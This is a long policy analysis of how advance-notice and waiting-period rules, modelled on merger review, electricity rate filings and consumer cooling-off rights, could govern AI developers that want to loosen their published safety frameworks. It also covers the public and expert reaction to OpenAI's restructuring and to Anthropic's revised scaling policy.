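A remedy does little if nobody uses it. For decades, American law has given consumers three days to cancel certain contracts. This right has been inexpensive, but Sovern's survey of businesses subject to it, *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), found that few of their customers ever cancelled. Customers were more likely to cancel if the business had told them about the right aloud as well as in writing. In Marketplace's *Cooling-off periods give consumers certain rights to change their mind* (2024), Sovern suggested that sellers might be offering better deals to avoid cancellations, or that the right might be useless.

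Harrison's *Cooling-off periods for consumers don't work* reports research in which customers kept what they had chosen even when the alternative was arguably better. About 30% responded only when the seller contacted them to ask whether they still wanted to opt in. This is another reason to prefer the British gambling rule, which requires a fresh decision before the change takes effect.

These findings weaken the claim that notice works wherever the recipient has a remedy. The remedy also has to be easy to use, and people have to know about it. But laid-off workers benefit from notice even though they can't stop the layoff. Recipients need something worth doing with the time, whether or not it involves using a legal right.

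A low response to advance notice may matter less for AI safety frameworks than for consumer contracts. One expert who finds a serious flaw in a proposed loosening can tell everybody, while a customer who cancels a contract helps only themselves.

### Who could use notice of a weakened safety framework?

A business that builds products on a developer's model could use 60 days' notice to test a competitor's model or ask for a contract that preserves the old safeguard. Its interest in doing so would depend on the safeguard. Many businesses would care a great deal if the developer weakened the security around customers' own data. If the developer weakened the filters that stop people from getting help with biological weapons, the product would work just as well for an ordinary customer and might refuse fewer harmless requests. Government departments are an exception because they have to consider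 public safety as well as the product.

Employees know more than others who relied on the promise, and may care more. During a notice period they could object, refuse to work on the launch or resign before it. Protest can work when employees organise. IBM cut its employees' future pensions in 1999, and after months of complaints, some to Congress, it let about 35,000 more people keep the old plan. But IBM's employees were defending their own pensions, whereas AI employees who own shares may gain from a loosening. Resigning also has a drawback for safety, since it leaves the developer with fewer people who would object next time.

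Investors can protect their savings by selling their shares, but that doesn't necessarily protect anyone else. A falling share price would get the managers' attention, but the price might rise instead if investors expect an earlier launch. Investors are most likely to object when the loosening exposes the developer to lawsuits or fines.

Members of the public can complain to the developer or to their representatives, but they have no contract to cancel and no shares to sell. Notice could also give people time to prepare, as it does under the layoff law, which requires notice to state officials as well as workers. A developer planning to weaken its biology filters could warn health agencies and the companies that make synthetic DNA, and those companies could tighten their checks on orders. It could also warn the people who maintain widely used software before weakening its safeguards against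 hacking. They might fix some serious flaws in 60 days, but health agencies could do little about vaccine stocks in that time.

A legislature could also let others act for the public. The EU's platform regulation allows organisations that represent business users to go to court on their behalf. Safety groups with a similar right could sue a developer that weakened a safeguard without giving notice, but they could not stop one that gave notice on time.

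## What changes when an authority can block the change during the wait?

When an authority can block a change, companies stop proposing many of the changes it would block. The best evidence comes from American merger control, where mergers between competitors increased sharply after Congress let smaller deals skip the waiting period. But the authority needs advance notice, a legal test to apply and enough staff to finish its review before the wait ends. No authority clearly has all three for changes to an AI safety framework.

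### American merger review, step by step

Until the 1970s, American companies could complete a merger and contest any government challenge afterwards. El Paso Natural Gas bought its only potential rival in one market, and the government's challenge lasted 17 years and went to the Supreme Court seven times, as Stapp (2019) recounts in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*. In 1976 Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which makes companies report large deals and wait before closing them.

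The FTC and the Department of Justice (DOJ) share the work of reviewing mergers, and their *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025* sets out the steps. The buyer and the seller each file a form and normally wait 30 days. If neither agency acts, the companies can close the deal. Before the 30 days end, an agency with concerns can issue a "second request" for more documents and data. The companies then have to wait until 30 days after both have substantially complied. After that, the agency generally has to persuade a federal court to stop them from closing.

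Suppose an AI developer had to follow the same steps before loosening a safeguard, and took 90 days to answer the second request.

| Date in 2027 | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer files the proposed change |
| 31 March | The authority issues a second request on the last day of the first wait |
| 29 June | The developer finishes answering |
| 29 July | The second wait ends, and the change takes effect unless a court has stopped it |

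The whole process takes 150 days, but the developer controls 90 of them. Answering questions slowly only postpones the change here, whereas under a fixed notice period the developer would gain from it, because the period would keep running.

Companies sometimes choose a longer wait. If reviewers need a little more time, the buyer can withdraw its filing and resubmit it, which starts a new 30-day period. The FTC says that filers control this step entirely and that it may help them avoid a costly second request. According to the FTC's *Withdraw and refile procedures tip sheet* (2025), the buyer must refile within two business days. It can avoid a second fee only once, and only if the deal has not materially changed. In the example, a developer that withdrew on 31 March and refiled on 2 April could have its answer in early May instead of late July.

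Companies can ask the agencies to end the wait early. The agencies granted 1,102 of the 1,374 requests made in the 2016 fiscal year, none of the 780 made in 2023, and 265 of the 911 made in 2025. These swings mostly reflect changes in agency policy, so the same statute can produce quite different waits.

Companies that close a deal before the waiting period ends can face a penalty of up to $53,088 a day. Three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the one being bought let the other two run parts of its business before their $1.4 billion deal closed. A similar daily penalty would probably not deter a large AI developer. A developer with annual revenue of $500 million takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty would be about 4% of its daily revenue.

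### Few deals get a close look

In the fiscal year ending September 2025, the agencies received 3,851 filings covering 2,006 transactions. They issued 41 second requests, covering about 2% of the deals eligible for one. They also took action against 18 deals, including two that the companies had not reported under the Act. Only five of these actions began as contested lawsuits. Of the other deals, the companies settled five as the agencies acted, restructured four and abandoned four. The agencies therefore exerted most of their influence by bargaining under the threat of a lawsuit.

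The form companies file determines what reviewers can see in 30 days. A longer form took effect on 10 February 2025 and required more detail about the companies and the markets where they compete. A federal court in Texas struck it down on 12 February 2026, so the agencies have gone back to the old form, though companies may still use the longer one. The FTC appealed, but *HSR Update* (2026), from the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, explains that the appeals court paused the case on 26 May while the FTC considers another revision. The FTC was aiming to publish any new proposal by the end of 2026.

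Both agencies consider the nearly 50-year-old form insufficient for modern deals. An AI authority would have the same difficulty if a developer had to send it only the old and new wording of a framework. To judge whether a higher capability threshold is safe, it would also need the test results that led the developer to propose the change.

### What happened when smaller mergers stopped waiting

In 2001 the main threshold for reporting mergers rose from roughly $10–15 million to $50 million. Smaller deals no longer had to wait, but the same kinds of mergers remained illegal, and the agencies could still challenge any deal they heard about.

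Wollmann (2019), in *Stealth Consolidation*, used this change to measure the waiting period's effect. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report, and within each group he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. Antitrust law mainly threatens mergers between competitors, so if the loss of review mattered, same-industry mergers should have increased only among the newly exempt deals.

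After some mergers became exempt from notification, notifications fell by 70%, and investigations of the newly exempt deals fell almost to zero. There were about 324 more mergers between competitors each year than expected from the comparison groups, according to Wollmann's *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (2018). The companies bought in those extra deals accounted for roughly $50 billion of output over ten years. The result barely changed when he excluded deals above $150 million, which might have made a poor comparison, or when he excluded software companies.

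Stapp accepted that the threshold had changed how companies behaved but objected to the word "stealth", because nothing in the data showed that the extra mergers did any harm. The industry categories were often at least ten times as broad as the markets in which companies competed. The agencies had also blocked very few mergers, an average of 13 a year before the change and 9 after. Perhaps companies had been avoiding mistaken enforcement or the expense of a review.

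The expense of filing cannot explain much, because it applies to all reportable mergers and only those between competitors increased. The rest of the objection is fair, but Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* has since answered it for one industry. It examined about 4,000 changes of ownership at American dialysis clinics between 1996 and 2017, about half of which companies had to report. When a purchase would have left patients with very little choice, the FTC made the buyer give up the clinic in nearly 90% of reported cases but almost never in exempt ones. After these exempt purchases, patients' survival rate fell by 2 percentage points from 86%, and the share who went to hospital rose by 4 points from 64%.

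Wollmann estimates that requiring companies to report all the dialysis deals would have produced $2.1 billion in benefits and cost the government $10 million. The cost is low partly because he expects companies to stop proposing deals they know the FTC would block. Both figures come from a model and leave out the companies' own costs. The enforcement gap, though, is direct evidence that a power to block does little if nobody has to tell the authority in time.

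Exempt companies also became more secretive. In *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, Wollmann found that deals with an undisclosed price rose by nearly 50% after 2001 relative to deals with a published one. Publishing the price may attract an investigation if the company hasn't reported the deal, but does the company no harm if it has. If AI developers had to file only material changes and decided for themselves which changes were material, they might likewise publish less about the changes they didn't file.

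### Electricity prices and a deadlocked regulator

Section 205 of the Federal Power Act, which covers wholesale electricity, is closer to an AI delay rule because it governs changes to a company's own published terms. A utility that wants to change a rate must give 60 days' notice to the public and to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). The new rate then takes effect unless FERC rejects the filing or suspends the rate for up to five months while it investigates. A rate filed on 1 March would normally apply from 30 April, but FERC could delay it until 30 September.

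Two features of FERC's rate review would suit safety frameworks. The filings are public, so customers and rivals can send FERC their objections, whereas merger filings are confidential. The utility also has to justify a higher rate, while in a merger case the government has to argue against the deal. An AI developer knows far more than any official about its models and safeguards, which is a good reason to make it justify loosening a commitment.

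How the suspension ends is harder to copy for AI commitments. If FERC hasn't decided after five months, the utility can charge the new rate, but FERC can later order it to refund customers with interest. A refund can correct an overcharge, but it can't undo the damage if a thief copies a model's weights under a weakened security rule. An AI authority would have to either decide before the suspension ends or be able to extend it.

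A regulator can also stay silent because its members disagree. In 2014 the four commissioners of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) split evenly over the results of an auction that committed New England's customers to about $3 billion in payments, so the results took effect automatically. When opponents sued, a federal appeals court held in 2016 that it had nothing to review, because FERC had never issued an order. Congress fixed this in 2018 by treating a deadlock as an order that opponents can challenge. An AI law that treats silence as approval needs a similar clause. Otherwise, a deadlock could let a loosening take effect that no court can review.

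### OpenAI's restructuring

The nearest AI case involved a company's structure, not its safety framework. On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced that it planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit that controlled the business would have received shares but given up control. Former employees and others urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, to prevent this.

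On 5 May 2025 OpenAI changed the plan so that the nonprofit would keep control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, 305 days after the first announcement, once both attorneys general had finished their reviews without opposing it. The attorneys general secured several conditions, including one that the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide questions of safety and security.

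OpenAI could not wait the attorneys general out. They had no deadline and could have sued, while OpenAI's investor SoftBank could reduce its investment if the restructuring wasn't complete by the end of 2025. OpenAI also faced public criticism and a lawsuit from Elon Musk, so the attorneys general may not have been the only reason it changed the plan. Still, the revised plan differed from the original on the main point in dispute, whereas most of the safety framework changes that critics have objected to were not revised in this way.

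The agreement also requires OpenAI to give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its corporate governance. That should cover an attempt to abolish the nonprofit's safety committee. It may not cover changes to the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI can raise a capability threshold without changing who governs the company.

### Who could block a weaker AI safeguard?

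The European Commission has had the strongest enacted powers since 2 August 2026. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models, and order the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice tell the Commission about framework changes, but neither the code nor the Act expressly lets it suspend a change while it investigates. It could tell a developer that the new framework is inadequate, and its power over the model would give that opinion weight.

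*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

| Proposal | What the authority could block | Does it cover framework changes? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised bill) | A dangerous model | Partly: the regulator would define a material change, but has no known veto over one |
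| MONITOR Act (bill) | Any advanced model without prior approval | No known veto |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Internal or external use of a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | No known veto, but the regulator could impose some limits directly |

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, said the July version would let an official suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release, and Hashim and colleagues think this would formalise what the Trump administration already does.

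The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and set standards for models. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. A developer could not loosen such a limit by editing its framework. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed.

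Control over a developer's framework is less necessary if an official has to approve each model release. The developer gains little by weakening its framework the week before a release, because the official can look at the actual safeguards. But a framework also covers models already in use. Suppose a developer releases an approved model in January and in June stops requiring two people to authorise a copy of its weights. A law that only checks releases could miss the change, because there is no new model to review in June. The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators would have the best chance of noticing it.

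### Too much work, or too close to the industry

Merger reviewers seem to have struggled when their workload rose suddenly. Reported deals rose from 1,637 in the 2020 fiscal year to 3,520 in 2021, but second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The share of deals that received one fell from 3.0% to 1.9%, and to 1.6% the following year. The extra deals may have been less worrying on average, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole drop.

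There would be far fewer framework changes. If twelve developers each proposed four loosenings a year, the authority would receive 48 filings, not many more than the 41 second requests that the merger agencies issued in 2025. The authority would be short of people who understand the subject, and the same people would probably be testing new models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that a proposed federal check before AI releases would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with every release.

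Authorities may also become too friendly to the companies they regulate. The US Justice Department sued in January 2025 to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) from buying its rival Juniper, then settled that June on condition that HPE sell one business and license some software. Roger Alford, a senior antitrust official whom the department dismissed soon afterwards, alleged that well-connected lobbyists had obtained the settlement over staff objections. The department maintained that it had settled on the merits. An authority that can block a change to an AI safety commitment can also negotiate over it, and a large AI developer can afford good lobbyists to influence the terms.

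Rules against capture can make it harder to recruit experts. In September 2026 the FTC abolished its requirement that former staff obtain clearance before working on certain matters. The FTC's *Rules of Practice* (2026) explains that the requirement duplicated other ethics rules and had deterred economists and technologists, who faced nothing similar at other agencies. An AI authority would recruit from an even smaller pool, and many of its candidates would have worked for the developers or hope to later.

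The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would leave much of the checking to independent organisations. That could relieve an overloaded regulator, but if developers choose and pay these organisations, the ones that approve readily may win more business. The Institute for Security and Technology suggested that government assessment might be faster and more independent, given that there are only about five leading laboratories.

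Political priorities also affect the wait. The law firm Akin (2026) finds that investigations involving second requests have become shorter in 2026 and credits the Trump administration's commitment to faster reviews. Companies benefit if reviewers have become more efficient, but the length of an investigation doesn't show how carefully they read the documents.

All these weaknesses matter more when silence counts as approval, as it does in merger review and under section 205, because an overloaded or unwilling authority lets a change through by doing nothing. The MONITOR Act would require a positive decision for model releases, which shifts the burden of a slow authority to the developer and to customers waiting for the model. That burden is usually smaller when the developer wants to loosen a safeguard, because it can still release the model under the existing one, which it wrote itself.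 The burden would be large if the existing safeguard had become unworkable and the authority took a year to reply.

An authority also needs legal grounds to block a change. Merger reviewers ask whether a deal may substantially lessen competition, a test judges have interpreted for decades. SB 53 sets no such test, so an official who received advance notice of a loosening under it could dislike the change but have no legal grounds to block it.

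## Does public scrutiny last as long as a notice period?

Most public attention would fade long before a 60-day notice period ended. Interest in a news event usually drops sharply within a week or two, so a developer that announced looser commitments could expect most of the headlines to be over by day 14. But the most detailed critiques of a safety framework can take weeks to write, so few people are still following the subject when they appear. These critiques matter only if somebody with influence over the developer reads them.

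Sceptics of delay rules expect the developer to wait out a week of criticism and then apply the change as planned. Supporters expect scrutiny to improve even as fewer people stay interested, because those who do have time to compare the old and new texts, find the weak points and approach regulators or customers.

### How quickly people lose interest

The economist Anthony Downs described the sceptics' pattern in 1972, using American concern about the environment as his example. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) lists his five stages. At first, a problem exists but attracts little notice. The public then discovers it with alarm and feels confident of solving it. Next, people realise how much a solution would cost. Interest gradually declines, and finally the problem falls into relative neglect. Downs relied on his own impressions, but researchers have since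 measured the decline in interest online.

García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, studied readership of Wikipedia articles about aircraft crashes. Daily views soon peaked and then fell quickly, and this first phase usually lasted between three and ten days. The number of deaths did not clearly affect how fast views fell. The deadliest crashes attracted more readers at the start, and among these crashes, those with more initial readers also had more readers weeks later. A serious loosening of an AI safety commitment might likewise lose public attention as fast as a minor one but leave more people still interested.

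Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, extended this to 8,921 events, nearly all of them deaths of well-known people. They describe daily views *t* days after the peak, as a share of the peak, with the equation

*S*(*t*) = *C*₁e^(−*βt*) + *C*₂*t*^(−*α*)

The first term stands for people with a temporary interest and the second for people with a lasting one. *C*₁ and *C*₂ set the sizes of the two groups. *β* was typically about 0.4, so the first group halves every 1.7 days. The second group shrinks much more slowly, with *α* at about 0.3, and becomes the larger one after 10 or 11 days. Between day 11 and day 90 it shrinks by only about half.

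This fits both predictions about notice periods, since most people leave quickly and a few stay. But Igarashi and colleagues assumed the two groups in their model. They counted page views and did not follow individual readers, so they can't tell whether the late readers were experts or people who had just heard the news. They also cite earlier research that found a similar decline over years, fast at first and then slower, in citations of papers and patents and in interest in songs, films and biographies.

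Public attention may also be getting shorter. Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, found that hashtags stayed in Twitter's top 50 for an average of 17.5 hours in 2013 but 11.9 hours in 2016. They think people now produce and consume content faster and so tire of each topic sooner. They found similar acceleration in film ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit discussions, but hardly any in scientific citations or Wikipedia traffic. If people who study safety frameworks behave more like scientists than like Twitter users, the acceleration may not affect them much.

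How long attention lasts also depends on the subject. *What Gets Media Attention and How Media Attention Evolves Over Time* (2017) reports that topics stayed among a country's ten most covered for a median of one day, but terrorism stayed there for 104 days in Syria because there was always more to report. On the link-sharing site Digg, according to *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion* (2015), interest faded fastest in political news and slowest in health news. A loosening that journalists treat as company politics might therefore lose public attention sooner than one they connect to a risk of disease.

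None of these researchers studied changes announced in advance. Unlike a plane crash, such a change has an effective date, which gives journalists a second occasion to write about it. Igarashi and colleagues collected only 300 days of data because interest often rises again around the anniversary of an event. A known effective date might revive interest in the same way, just when the developer has to decide whether to go ahead.

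### What a burst of attention leaves behind

Downs expected that even after the public lost interest, a problem that had been through the cycle would receive more attention and effort on average than one the public had never discovered.

Peters and Hogwood tested this with 2,071 changes to the structure of the US federal government between 1933 and 1982, such as creating, replacing or abolishing an agency. In five policy areas, activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it. In welfare, for example, there were 11 changes in the 1930s, 10 in the 1940s and 7 in the 1950s, then 35 in the 1960s and 25 in the 1970s.

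The 66% figure is a little high because the paper's "1970s" runs until the middle of 1982. Transport had 22 changes in that longer period and about 20 in each decade before its peak, so its yearly rate did not rise. Reorganising an agency is also different from scrutinising a policy. But the paper's explanation is plausible. An agency created during a burst of concern has staff, a budget and a client group, which remain after press coverage fades.

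California's SB 53 similarly requires AI developers to publish changes to their frameworks, whether or not anybody is interested at the time. Critics also have a reason to continue when somebody can still act on their criticism. The campaign against OpenAI's first restructuring plan lasted for months, partly because two attorneys general still had a decision to make.

### The reaction to Anthropic's version 3.0

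In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety framework and dropped the language about pausing. The rewrite is the best test so far of how scrutiny of a safety framework develops. It took effect on 24 February, the day it was published, so outsiders who had not seen a draft were reacting to a finished change.

News coverage began immediately. TIME interviewed Anthropic, and Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* had summarised the interview by 25 February. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* (2026) followed on 27 February. One outsider, Chris Painter of METR, had been able to prepare because he had reviewed an early draft, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). He told TIME that Anthropic seemed to be moving its safety plans into "triage mode". Private consultation can improve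 a text, but the company chooses whom to ask.

Longer analyses took weeks. Williams and Freund had published theirs by 17 March, three weeks after the change. They wrote that their first reaction was "rather negative" but that they became more positive after studying the new policy closely. A notice period could therefore help a developer with a good case, because some critics will change their minds after the first headlines.

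Mowshowitz published the most substantial critique in two parts, on 1 and 3 April. The first, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: A Matter of Trust*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, though he thought admitting this openly was better than quietly breaking them later. Much of his evidence was years old, including comments critics had kept in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, insisted that the conditions for a pause were very clear. Hubinger answered that he had only meant the policy stated where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing.

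His second post, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3: Dive Into The Details*, went through the text and raised points too detailed for a headline. For example, the policy no longer listed hacking among the dangers Anthropic tested for, and it required nothing before a model's release. He also complained that Anthropic could still rewrite its commitments whenever it liked, and said he would take the word "commitments" more seriously if changing them required "some slower and clear procedure". Anthropic had replaced version 3.0 with version 3.1 the day before this post appeared.

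The table compares these dates with an illustrative calculation of how much public attention would have remained if Anthropic had published version 3.0 on 24 February with a notice period. If attention halves every week, the share left after *t* days is 2^(−*t*/7). This half-life is an assumption, not a measurement of interest in Anthropic.

| Notice period | Change takes effect | Attention left | Analyses available by then |
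|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10 March | 25% | News reports |
| 30 days | 26 March | 5% | Also Williams and Freund |
| 60 days | 25 April | 0.3% | Also both posts by Mowshowitz |
| 90 days | 25 May | 0.01% | The same |

A two-week notice period would have ended while there was still a fair amount of public attention, but it might have been too short for any long analysis to appear. Sixty days would have been enough for all the long analyses, but by then almost no public attention would have remained. No notice period gives critics both public attention and enough time for long analyses, although writers might finish sooner if they knew the effective date. Anthropic was also in a dispute with the US Department of War that spring, which probably took up some of its critics' time.

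*The Half-Life of a Tweet* (2023) defines the half-life of news coverage differently, as the time until half of the articles about an event have appeared. If coverage decays exponentially, the two definitions give the same figures, so about 5% of the articles would appear after the first 30 days. The calculation probably underestimates attention over the longer periods, because it leaves out the small group that Igarashi and colleagues found losing interest slowly. With that group included, attention on day 90 might be around half a per cent of the peak, which is dozens of times the figure in the table.

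The detailed criticism did not reverse the main decision. The clarifications in version 3.1 suggest that the company will fix its wording within weeks but is much less willing to reconsider its strategy. Perhaps it would have been more flexible before the policy took effect, because it had already defended the change in public by the time anyone could object.

Nine months later, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, described criticism of Anthropic as mounting among people concerned with AI safety, though not specifically because of version 3.0. The article covered a six-week delay to Anthropic's next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking and might extend the delay in January.

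In April Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause, and he asked readers to remind him. A six-week pause may not be long enough to count, and it may not have been costly either, since Anthropic's shares rose on the news. But people can still use his April post to judge what the company did in November, long after most of them stopped thinking about version 3.0.

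### Backlashes at WhatsApp, Unity and Apple

Technology companies have often announced unpopular changes some time before applying them. Three of the best-known cases had different outcomes, and in a fourth, Google got almost everything it wanted.

| Change | Notice | What objectors could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp privacy terms, 2021 | 35 days, extended to 131 | Switch to another app | Postponed, then applied |
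| Unity runtime fee, 2023 | 111 days | Change software, withdraw advertising | Revised after 10 days, cancelled after a year |
| Apple photo scanning, 2021 | No exact date | Test the technology, complain, stop using iCloud Photos | Postponed after 29 days, later dropped |
| Google privacy policy, 2012 | 37 days | Complain to regulators, close accounts | Applied on time |

In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users to accept new privacy terms by 8 February or lose access. Many wrongly believed that its owner, Facebook, would be able to read their private messages. Millions downloaded rival apps, and Telegram announced 25 million new users in three days. On 15 January WhatsApp postponed the deadline to 15 May and used the time to explain the terms. It then applied them without changing their substance, but dropped its plan to restrict people who refused.

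This is the sceptics' best case, because the company waited until most users had calmed down. The extra months still helped regulators. India's competition authority opened an investigation in March 2021 and fined WhatsApp's owner about $25 million in 2024. The fine came more than three years after the terms took effect, which would be far too late to deal with a weakened safeguard on a dangerous model.

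Unity makes software that many studios use to build video games. In September 2023 it announced that from January it would charge studios up to 20 cents each time someone installed a successful game, including games already on sale. Some studios switched off Unity's advertising service, which cost Unity money immediately, and others said they would build their next games with a competitor's software. Ten days after the announcement, Unity exempted existing games and its smallest customers. Its chief executive left in October, and a new one cancelled the fee a year after the announcement.

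In August 2021, Apple announced that later that year it would start checking photos for known images of child abuse as people uploaded them from their phones. Privacy groups feared that governments would make Apple search for other material. Within two weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted a version of the matching software from Apple's own devices and shown that it could treat two unrelated pictures as identical. Apple replied that the final version would be different, but it postponed the plan on 3 September and dropped it in December 2022. The delay may have left children unprotected, and an abuse victim later sued Apple for abandoning the plan.

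The first concessions all came within a month, and at WhatsApp and Unity within 11 days, while public anger was near its height. So the length of the notice period seems to have mattered less than whether the change had taken effect. Unity, for example, could revise its fee before anyone had paid it. The companies also had an immediate reason to listen because customers were leaving or threatening to leave, whereas few customers would leave an AI developer over a weaker safeguard against biological weapons.

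Google's case in 2012 looks closer to that. In January it announced that it would combine more than 60 privacy policies and share data between its services from 1 March. European regulators asked it to wait while they examined the plan, and 36 American attorneys general wrote to object. Google went ahead on the planned date. France and Spain later imposed fines that were trivial for a company of its size. The European regulators could only ask for a delay, whereas the attorneys general in OpenAI's case could sue.

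Famous cases also make objections seem more common than they are. Researchers at Princeton have collected more than a million versions of privacy policies from over 130,000 websites, and only a handful of those changes can ever have made the news. In March 2023, Zoom changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it train AI on customers' calls, and hardly anyone noticed until a website reported it that August. Zoom then rewrote the terms within days. A 60-day notice period starting in March would have expired before the criticism began, because nobody had read the text rather than because people had stopped caring.

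### Who comments on proposed rules

American government agencies have much more experience than AI developers in asking for public comments. An agency must normally publish a proposed rule, accept comments on it (often for 30 to 60 days), and answer the significant ones in the final version. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection.

Businesses write most of the comments on technical rules. Jason and Susan Webb Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Over half came from businesses and only about 6% from public interest groups. The final rules tended to move toward what businesses wanted. Wendy Wagner and colleagues found a larger imbalance in 90 rules on toxic air pollution. Industry wrote more than 80% of the comments, while public interest groups commented on only about half of the rules.

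Agencies do revise their proposed rules, but they seldom rewrite them from scratch. In Marissa Golden's study of eleven rules, most of the changes were modest. The revision of Anthropic's policy from version 3.0 to 3.1 roughly fits this pattern. A modest change is still worthwhile if it closes a serious loophole, and a few knowledgeable comments can achieve that.

A large number of comments achieves much less. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules in 2017, it received about 22 million comments and went ahead with the repeal. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake, including 7.7 million from one college student who opposed the repeal and 8.5 million from a campaign funded by broadband companies that supported it.

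Under Facebook's old rules, a user vote on a policy change bound the company if at least 30% of users took part. In 2012 Facebook proposed abolishing these votes and held a last one on the proposal. About 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against it, but Facebook had a billion users, so a binding result would have needed some 300 million votes. Facebook abolished the system. The low turnout made user interest look negligible, even though more than half a million people had objected.

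A developer's comment period would differ from an agency's in two ways. The developer would not have to respond to comments unless its framework or a law required it, so it could collect objections for 60 days and ignore them all. The best-funded comments might also support loosening the commitment, since many business customers would like a cheaper or less restricted model. Independent researchers would have to provide most of the opposition, usually without pay.

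### Groups that watch for changes

A few organisations now make it less likely that a loosening goes unnoticed. The Midas Project, a small American nonprofit, runs AI Safety Watchtower, which records changes to the policies on AI developers' websites. Open Terms Archive, which began inside the French foreign ministry, does the same for the terms of many online services. Their software regularly downloads each document and shows which words have changed since the last saved copy. A person then decides whether the changes matter.

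These groups use software to keep watching after a week, when Zoom's critics had lost interest. They can also check whether a company meets a deadline. xAI had promised to revise its draft safety framework within three months, and the Midas Project pointed out in May 2025 that the deadline had passed. xAI still didn't release the final version until August.

New laws give such groups more grounds for complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denied this and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. A notice period would let a tracker point out such ambiguities before a launch depended on them.

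Developers that dislike this attention can make tracking harder. Unity used to keep its terms in an archive where anyone could see each edit. It removed the archive before announcing the runtime fee, and later explained that hardly anyone had been looking at it. But such an archive can be useful even with very few readers, as long as one of them tells others when something important changes.

Trackers also depend on what developers publish, so their software would not detect a change during the 30 days that SB 53 seems to allow before publication. The groups are also vulnerable because they are small. In 2025, during its lawsuit with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, and answering a large company's lawyers takes time that a handful of people would otherwise spend reading policies.

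## How do emergency and competitor exceptions get round a delay?

An exception weakens a delay most when whoever wants to skip the wait also decides whether the exception applies. Sweden and Finland prevent this by requiring such large majorities that most of the opposition has to agree. American agencies and employers decide for themselves, though they may have to defend the decision in court. AI developers also decide for themselves whether their parity exceptions apply. In their case the wait may never begin, because a developer can lower a safeguard under the exception without changing its framework.

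### Five sixths in Sweden and Finland

Under *The Instrument of Government* (2024), the constitutional committee can waive Sweden's nine-month minimum if five sixths of its members agree. The committee has 17 members, so a waiver needs 15 votes and any three members can block it. The committee must also report the waiver to the full chamber. The proposal still needs two votes with an election in between, so the exception only shortens the time for debate.

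It is unclear how often the committee has used this power. From April 2027, Strömmer's reform will lengthen the deadline to ten months, so the parties do not seem to find it too strict.

Finland's exception goes further. A constitutional amendment normally has to wait until after an election and then win two thirds of the votes cast. But if five sixths of those voting declare it urgent, the same parliament can adopt it immediately with a two-thirds majority. Finland used this procedure in October 2018 to let the authorities read private communications for intelligence purposes without suspecting a particular crime. This allowed parliament to pass the intelligence laws that depended on the amendment before the April 2019 election. The governing parties were far short of five sixths, so they needed opposition votes.

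In July 2024 parliament used the same procedure for a temporary law that departed from the constitution by allowing border guards to turn away asylum seekers. It passed by 167 votes to 31, two more than the 165 that made up five sixths of those voting. The law was due to expire after a year, but in 2025 parliament extended it to the end of 2026.

During the twentieth century, Finland passed hundreds of laws that departed from its constitution, and the constitution of 2000 was meant to end the practice. Such exceptions have therefore become rarer over the long run, although the votes since 2018 suggest a modest revival.

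### Good cause and unforeseeable layoffs

American agencies can skip public comment on a new rule if they find "good cause", meaning that comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. They must publish their reasons with the rule, and a court reviews the finding only if somebody sues.

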